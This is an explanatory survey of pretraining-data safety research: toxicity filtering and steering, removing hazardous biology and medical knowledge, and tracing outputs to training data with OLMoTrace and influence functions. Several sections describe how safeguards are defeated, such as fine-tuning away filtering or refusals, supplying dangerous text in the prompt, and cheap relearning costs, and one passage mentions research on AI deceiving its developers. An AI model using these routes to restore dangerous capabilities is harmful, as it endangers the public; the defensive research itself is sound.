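The strictest filter halved toxic output. Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output nearly as much as the word list while removing a third less text, which is another reason to avoid word lists. One weakness is that Perspective was used both to filter the training text and to score most of the output, so a model could do well partly by avoiding anything Perspective rates as toxic, even if it is harmless.

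The last two columns show the drawbacks of removing toxic text. Models trained without it were worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task, which matters to anyone building a content moderator. They were also worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. The researchers suggest that having less training text may explain this second result, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the model improved at both tasks when they removed the *least* toxic 8% of the corpus (bottom row). However, the differences in question answering are small, and each version was pretrained only once.

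Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise recognising toxicity and deal with toxic output later. Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2. According to *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), Meta chose not to filter unsafe text comprehensively and warned that the model could behave harmfully without careful post-training.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reducing toxicity after training. They trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

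One of these was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers first find a direction in that activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, and then push the model away from the toxic side. This works badly if the direction for toxicity overlaps with directions for other things, because the push affects those as well. Li and colleagues measure the overlap like this:

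**entanglement of a concept = the largest |cosine| between its direction and any other concept's direction**

A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that two concepts share a direction. In a toy model with 12 patterns to learn and only 4 dimensions to store them in, a rare pattern was more entangled than the others, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. They argue that toxicity is such a rare pattern in a cleaned corpus. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity recognised toxic text better when the models had been trained with 4chan data, by about one percentage point on average.

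The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data, which gave the best results with steering. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, and lower is better for both measures.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean / 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean / 4chan | Loss: clean / 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
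| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Untreated, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. When both models received the same treatment, the 4chan model was always less toxic. The difference was most striking with strong steering, but that comparison is the least fair because the 4chan model's predictions became much worse. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model resulted in similar prediction loss (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on the other test.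 The evidence from DPO is stronger, because it worsened both models' predictions by about the same amount and left the 4chan model clearly less toxic on both tests.

With strong steering, an automated attack on 200 harmful requests also succeeded less often against the 4chan model (38.5%, compared with 46%), though the difference could be due to chance. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%. Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with extra harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit might come from more varied text rather than from 4chan's abusive content.

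Both camps accept that post-training mostly hides toxic behaviour without erasing what the model learned. *Detoxification for LLM* therefore argues for cleaning the corpus, so that the model learns less toxicity to begin with. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* cites an early experiment that supports this, in which small models pretrained with human preferences were less toxic than fine-tuned ones. Li and colleagues argue instead that if the model is going to learn about toxicity anyway, it should learn it well enough for developers to control.

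Which approach is right seems to depend on who runs the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can make sure the steering stays on, so the results after treatment are the relevant ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch steering off or undo the model's good behavior with further training, and might then get something closer to the first row of the table, where the clean model does better. This leaves open what to do about hazardous science, where the knowledge itself is dangerous.

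The policies also require different knowledge of the corpus:

| Policy | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Block sites | Every page's address, and what else is on the blocked sites |
| Block words | The subjects and dialects of the documents that the list removes |
| Set a threshold | The score of every document, and the classifier's error rates for each dialect and type of source |
| Rewrite | The original and new text side by side, including which stereotypes survived |
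| Keep some toxic text | How much the corpus already contains, and how the model responds to post-training at several different amounts |

The essential evidence for the first three policies is in the text that the developer threw away, which outsiders could recover for C4 only because Google had published its scripts. The last policy takes the most work because a developer with an ordinary web crawl would have to estimate the amount of toxic text with classifiers that often disagree about what is toxic. Li and colleagues knew their proportions because they had mixed two labelled sources themselves.

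## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers filter abusive text out of training data to change the language a model produces. Some also remove facts about subjects such as virology to limit what the model learns. These subjects are often "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

Removing dangerous material from the training data leaves much less knowledge in the model for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to teach it the subject. The usual safeguard is to train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the knowledge in the parameters, so a user who finds the right wording may still get it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away. "Unlearning" methods try to erase the knowledge from the finished model, but a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to restore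 it.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training matched models with and without text on dangerous biology. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. As a stand-in for the dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics such as virology and bioterrorism. Its questions are related to dangerous knowledge but are fairly harmless themselves.

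The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the test's subjects. The final list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further checks, as 92% of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to a classifier, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell the dangerous topics from ordinary biology and general text.

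Looking up words takes very little computing, and the classifier only has to read the remaining 8%. Filtering the whole corpus used 0.83% as much computing as training a model and took a day and a half on 80 processors.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture. Each saw 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of more specialised data in a stage like Olmo 3's midtraining. They differed in the filtering:

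| Model | Web documents removed | Later-stage documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.4% (word list only) | 5.0% (word list, then classifier) |
| Strong filter | 8.4% (word list only) | 9.4% (word list only) |

The strong filter is cruder because it deletes everything that the word list flags. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Any difference between them should therefore come from the content of their training data rather than the amount.

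The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's recall at 98% and its precision at 44%. It caught nearly all the target documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not targets.

### What the filtered models knew

A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they removed every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they didn't show the model the options together, but measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

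The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. The team found no overall loss in abilities unrelated to biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

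Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, got a smaller effect in an experiment that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the accuracy above chance:

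**share of ability kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 67%**

The unfiltered model knew so little that the test had little to measure. Ordinary science, code and prose showed no significant drop.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that scores well doesn't always make a good filter. They compared six ways of detecting dangerous text on example documents written by a language model. The best, a large model given written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on all the data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the example documents.

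### Putting the knowledge back

To test how well the filtering would hold up in an open-weight model, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards in the comparison. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, so they could remove a fragile safeguard without noticing.

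Still, 10,000 steps is not a lot of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands, but they hope the text will be hard to get. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would presumably take more expertise. But nobody has established how much text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be, so it is hard to say how much protection the difficulty of getting it provides.

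It is also somewhat unclear what the experiment measured. Using the same models, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that relearning speed depends partly on how a model's weights represent what it computes, so missing knowledge alone does not guarantee slow relearning.

### Information in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself.

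The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the information without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can read and combine fifty papers that the person would not understand. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even benefit from the weakness, by giving approved scientists a version connected to a specialised database and everyone else the version without it.

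Circuit breaking helped here because it impaired the models' answers even when the prompt included the abstract. Models with both safeguards also resisted two other attacks better than models with only one: prompts containing sample questions and answers, and direct interference with the model's internal activity. But no combination of safeguards withstood further training followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

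The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then mixed the false documents into the later stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better on the test.

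### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) includes a web page about growing vegetables in water that mentions food poisoning in a single sentence. Keeping the page to preserve the gardening information also teaches the model a little medicine. Such fragments can add up, as when OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

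Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their stand-in for dangerous knowledge was medicine, and they wanted the model to remain good at biology. They tried two methods, which both change the loss, the measure of bad prediction that training reduces:

**loss = −(m₁ log p₁ + m₂ log p₂ + m₃ log p₃ + ...)**

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, and m is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. In "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch", neither method directly trains the model to predict "inserted the catheter". The first method, loss masking, leaves those words in the input when the model predicts the rest of the sentence. The second, removal, blanks them out, so the input is "The nurse ___ ___ ___ and went to lunch". Removal makes the text less coherent but keeps the medical words out completely.

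Both methods need a label for every token, and nobody has a large collection of text with the medical words marked. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. The labelling went like this:

1. One Claude model described what each feature responds to, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions, about 600 medical features remained.
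2. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above average).
3. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features at all, so that it covered "inserted the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running this on a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs much less. It uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on the general-purpose model that O'Brien and colleagues had used. Training the classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to make, worked only slightly less well.

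Token filtering did better than document filtering because it removes less of the harmless text for the same amount of medical text removed. The researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered ones were consistently better at biology.

### Larger models

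The effect of filtering increased with model size. Rathi and Radford express it as a slowdown:

**slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well**

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, training slowed by a factor of about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The second number is so large partly because a model makes most of its progress early in training, so a moderate gap in prediction translates into a huge gap in computing. Other tests confirm the gap. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology.

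The gap widens because an unfiltered model improves at medicine as it grows, while a filtered one has little medical text to learn from. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues saw it in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. But all these models are tiny compared with those behind leading chatbots. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

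Labeling mistakes are a problem even in small models. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, filtering quickly became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

### Knowledge and dispositions

This seems to conflict with the toxicity experiments, in which models trained on more abusive text were sometimes easier to make polite. O'Brien and colleagues noticed the conflict and tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, whose developers had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. These models were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting further training.

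Their explanation is that filtering works for knowledge but not for what they call propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as rudely. Knowledge consists of precise facts that only a small part of the corpus contains. A model can't work out the incubation period of a rare disease if its training data contains nothing about that disease. Rudeness needs no special facts. Every model learns the words "you", "are" and "stupid" from harmless text, so it may need very few examples to combine them into an insult.

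The 4chan experiment fits this explanation, since even the model trained without any 4chan text was fairly toxic. Models can also pick up some traits from data that never mentions them, and filtering by topic would not catch that data.

Rathi and Radford's experiment on refusals gives more direct but mixed evidence. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones, although lacking medical knowledge might be expected to make this task harder. The researchers suggest that the model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because insults use familiar words. However, models trained with *document* filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so removing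 knowledge doesn't automatically make a model easier to control.

O'Brien and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis, and some subjects involve both sides of it. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers. Such a paper contains facts about how developers monitor models, and it may also make deception seem like normal behaviour for an AI. If the hypothesis is right, removing the paper would be more effective at limiting what the model learns about monitoring than at making it less likely to deceive.

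### Stronger and more flexible versions

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the corpus, then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much further training it took before models with about a billion parameters could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model:

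| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore, but it also made the model somewhat worse at biology. Even two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because a model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning how people write them, while answering questions takes more than that. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still behind the document-filtered one when the attack ended, but no longer behind the token-filtered one.

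The results for protein models are more discouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. This made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viruses and left them about as good at everything else, although most of the loss was in a single virus family. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model. There is also less reason here to hope that suitable data will be hard to find, because the sequences came from a public database.

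Filtering also means that a company has to run two separate models if it wants one for vaccine researchers and another for the public. It can make the researchers' model by training the filtered one further on the missing text, which is cheaper than starting from scratch. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues avoid the need for two models by training on the dangerous text but confining what the model learns from it to a small, separate set of parameters. Deleting those parameters after training removes the knowledge, and leaving them in gives the researchers their version. Roland and colleagues trained a model with four such sets, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and a single training run gave results close to those of separately filtered models.

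This approach is also less affected by a classifier's mistakes. In an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model was supposed to learn English but not Spanish. Ordinary filtering quickly lost much of its effect when even a little Spanish slipped through. With separate parameters, what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish still mostly ended up in the parameters set aside for Spanish. However, the approach slowed learning, by about 6% in a larger experiment with Wikipedia.

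### What developers do

Several large developers filter out dangerous science, but they publish few details. OpenAI reports that it filtered the data for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Outsiders can't tell from either statement which documents are missing. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the leading companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything."

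Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and presents removable modules as a possible alternative, though Anthropic has not used them in its Claude models. The paper warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models, says it is still researching whether the two can be separated.

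The lack of detail matters most when developers cite filtering as a reason to publish a model's weights, as some have done, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). To check such a filter, an outsider would need to see what it removed. But a sorted collection of dangerous documents would help an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs for safety. A developer could still publish the filter's error rates and the share of text removed from each source, or let a trusted body inspect the removed documents.

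### Text about medicine and text that teaches it

Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies tokens about medicine, while the aim is to remove tokens that make a model good at medicine. These sets overlap a lot, which is why the method works, but they differ. A list of hospital addresses is about medicine but teaches almost none of it. The classifier would leave in a statistics lesson that never mentions a patient, even though the lesson could help a model interpret a drug trial.

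Rathi and Radford suggest choosing what to remove by estimating each piece of text's effect on the model. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for such estimates, includes a small test. The researchers trained the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly of the biology it had missed, and estimated how much each token helped it on the WMDP-Bio questions. Then they repeated the training without the most helpful 10% of tokens. The model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. A comparison with a topic classifier would have been more informative, because random removal is easy to beat. The estimates also require a model that has already learned the dangerous material, so a developer would have to train one before knowing what to remove from the next model's training data.

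## Tracing an output back to training examples

The token estimates in *Bergson* are an example of training data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for something a model does. "Tracing" an output can mean either of two tasks. Suppose a chatbot writes "The nurse sighed and put down her clipboard." A researcher with the training corpus can search it for similar text, and may find that exact sentence in a romance novel. Or the researcher can ask which examples changed the model so that it wrote "her". The novel may have had almost no effect on that word. The corpus contains a huge number of other sentences about nurses, so the model would probably have written "her" without the novel.

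A search tool can find the novel in seconds. It is much harder to find out what made the model write "her", because that requires working out what the model would have written if it had been trained on different data.

### Finding matching text with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace is a public tool from Ai2 that highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data, and shows the documents they occur in. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe five steps:

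1. Starting from each token of the answer, the tool uses a suffix array to find the longest stretch that also occurs in the corpus. Matches can't run past the end of a sentence, and the tool drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps only the rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. For each of these, it fetches up to 10 passages from the corpus, picking at random if there are more.
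4. It merges overlapping matches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, an old search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt plus the model's answer.

In the second step, the tool measures a match's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of all its tokens. Five words that each make up a hundredth of all text give a product of one in 10 billion. Two words that each occur once in a million give one in a trillion, so the tool ranks the two unusual words above the five common ones. An earlier version kept the longest matches instead and found less relevant documents.

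Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, and it took about 4.5 seconds per answer. An expert rated the relevance of the documents an early version found from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. The team then adjusted the settings, using GPT-4o as the rater, and the average rose from 1.73 to 1.82 for the top document and from 1.28 to 1.50 for the top five. These ratings measure how well a document fits the answer's subject, not whether it affected the answer.

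OLMoTrace is good for checking sources. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found pages with the same words, and a reader could open them and judge whether to trust them. It also found a line from a Tolkien-style story, "I'm going on an adventure", in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction.

### Why a match is not a cause

OLMoTrace was less useful when the programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. Willison (2025) reports in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that the model wrongly wrote that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace explained neither mistake, and none of the documents it matched had anything to do with Willison. One match was the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about another man.

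A model trained on thousands of biographies will produce that phrase with or without this particular page. The search would also miss a page from which the model learned the mistake in different words. TURF, a tool for post-training data, matches descriptions of a text's features instead. If a phrase occurs in a million documents, the ten shown are a random sample.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output, or even as evidence for what it says. Ai2's publicity has been less consistent. *Going beyond open data* (Liu et al., 2025), the launch post, says the tool shows where models "may have learned" certain word sequences, which is fair. But in the Olmo 3 announcement, quoted by Willison, Ai2 promises that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why", which OLMoTrace can't show. At most, a very long and unusual match is good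 evidence that the model memorised a text, because coincidence is unlikely.

### Influence functions

Nobody can run a separate ablation for each of billions of documents. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate without retraining how removing an example would affect a model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

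The idea starts from a trained model whose parameters have the lowest possible average loss. Each example still has a gradient, which is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise its loss fastest, but the gradients of all the examples together cancel out. Now give one example slightly more weight. The gradients no longer cancel, so the parameters shift to reduce that example's loss. The shift makes the model worse at other examples, and the parameters stop where the two effects balance again. This small shift also changes the model's loss on the query, the output that the researcher wants to explain:

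**influence = −(gradient of the query's loss) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the example's loss)**

In symbols, this is −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example). The example's gradient determines the direction and strength of its effect on the parameters. If the model already predicts an example perfectly, the gradient is close to zero, so the example has hardly any influence.

The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Where it curves sharply, even a small shift in the parameters would make the model much worse at the rest of the data. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the shift small in those directions and large in directions where the loss curves only slightly. The query's gradient then converts the shift into a change in the query's loss.

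The minus sign reflects the fact that training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A negative influence therefore means giving the example more weight would make the output more likely. Some papers omit the minus sign so that helpful examples get positive scores. Each example in a corpus of n examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, so multiplying its influence by −1/n estimates the effect of removing it.

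### A case with ten numbers

Suppose the training data is the numbers 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 14, and the model is a single number θ that should be as close to them as possible. The loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)², so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5.

For the example 14, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, and the Hessian is 1 everywhere. Giving 14 more weight therefore raises θ at a rate of −1 × (−9) = 9, so removing it should change θ by −1/10 × 9 = **−0.9**. The other nine numbers add up to 36, so their mean is 4 and the true change is **−1.0**.

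The full formula also needs a query. If the query is the number 3, its loss is ½(5 − 3)² = 2 and its gradient is 5 − 3 = 2. The influence of 14 on it is −2 × 1 × (−9) = 18, which is positive, so 14 makes the model worse at predicting 3. Removing 14 should lower the query's loss by 1.8, but the loss actually falls by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5.

The estimates are slightly wrong because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight, and removing one number out of ten is a large change. With ten thousand numbers, the error would almost disappear, but removing a large group would increase it. In the ten-number example, the estimated change in θ from removing both 8 and 14 is −0.3 − 0.9 = −1.2, while the true change is −1.5.

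Koh and Liang used a simple classifier for handwritten digits to test predictions of how removing a training example would change a model's output. They took the 500 training images with the most estimated influence on one test image, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in the model's loss on the test image matched closely.

They also used a classifier that distinguishes 1s from 7s to show why the Hessian matters. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a certain test image of a 7. With the full formula, they found that some of these training images made the model less sure the test image was a 7, because they looked so different from it.

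### Why large models need approximations

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that makes 49 billion billion entries, which would take up nearly 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. They directly estimate the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, which they need only once per query, and then multiply the result by each example's gradient. But each of those gradients is also as long as the model's list of parameters, and a language model has billions of training documents. More recent methods simplify further:

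| Method | Main simplification |
|---|---|
| GradSim, Grad-Dot | Leave out the Hessian and just compare the two gradients |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Treat each layer separately and build its part of the Hessian from much smaller tables |
| TRAK, TrackStar | Compress the gradients and estimate the curvature from the compressed versions |

Large models also break the formula's assumptions that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss does not have such a simple shape, and developers usually stop training before the loss stops falling. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the standard mathematical fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example.

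Researchers who trace outputs to training data usually score only a sample of the data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions to study where Olmo 3's social reasoning comes from. They sampled 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents and added up the influence scores in each of 576 categories. Answers to questions about social situations relied unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people dealing with one another.

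To test the influence ranking, the researchers made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the top-ranked documents in the literature category. Its score on the social questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is decent evidence that the ranking is meaningful, but unlearning alters a finished model, and a model trained without those documents might have learned the same things from others.

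### Concept Influence

An ordinary influence function explains a single output, including its incidental details. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example from a model they had fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. Influence functions traced this answer to training data about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and "culinary experiences".

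Kowal and colleagues instead start from a concept inside the model, such as malice. They measure how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction that represents the concept. The formula stays the same except that the gradient of this measurement replaces the gradient of the query's loss. The method then looks for examples that made the model more malicious, rather than examples that made it write the exact words of its answer. For the revenge answer, it found training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

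Researchers tested Concept Influence by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half normal and half bad. The bad halves contained dangerous medical advice, insecure code, wrong maths or extreme opinions. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had a language model rate the result for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on *only the top-ranked examples* raised the "evil" score. For insecure code, the score was about 1 with the full dataset and about ten times as high with only the top-ranked examples.

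This accuracy brings no gain in speed. Kowal and colleagues derive two simpler, faster methods as approximations of Concept Influence. Vector Filter measures how strongly the concept is active when the model processes a training example. Projection Difference subtracts from that measurement how active the concept is in the model's own response to the same prompt, so an example scores high only if it would teach the model something new.

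| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two times exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian. At these speeds, and assuming documents of similar length, scoring the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2 on the same hardware would take about 6 years with Vector Filter and nearly 120 years with Concept Influence. All of these methods are therefore much more practical for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data.

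The fast methods work well when the bad examples resemble the bad behaviour. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the wrong maths, presumably because arithmetic mistakes don't resemble evil behaviour, but it did best of all on a real dataset of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

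### Whether influence functions find the right data

People can find some connection between almost any document and an output, so a list of influential examples usually looks plausible whether or not it is correct. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore created test cases with known answers. They chose a type of sentence, such as those containing "himself" or "herself", and trained one small model on a corpus that included these sentences and another on the same corpus without them. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for these questions, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

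The results in November 2026 depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples had the right construction. For two other grammatical patterns, the best figure was 51%, and for "himself" and "herself" it was 30%. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, it was 35% with one corpus and 26% with another. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. GradSim, which ignores the Hessian, was consistently the weakest.

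BM25, which doesn't use the model, found the "himself" and "herself" sentences perfectly because they contain the words it searches for. It did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three patterns.

Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. A model could also learn that "the boy hurt himself" is right and "the boy hurt herself" is wrong from "the boy hurt his knee", and sentences like this were common among the highest-ranked examples. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which removing such indirect evidence lowered accuracy. For facts, 66% of the top examples from K-FAC contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. A model may well learn to guess "Warsaw" partly from seeing the word so often. But the top examples also included fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably scored high because of how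 the researchers adjusted the scores for size.

The test was also easier than real life because each ranking compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, so the method could focus on the difference between them. For two of the four patterns, the method could not find the right data from the correct sentence alone.

### Repeated facts and diluted scores

Real corpora repeat the same fact in many documents, and most attribution methods handle this poorly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. No other document could have taught the model these facts. The team varied how many documents stated each fact and checked what share of those documents each method ranked at the top.

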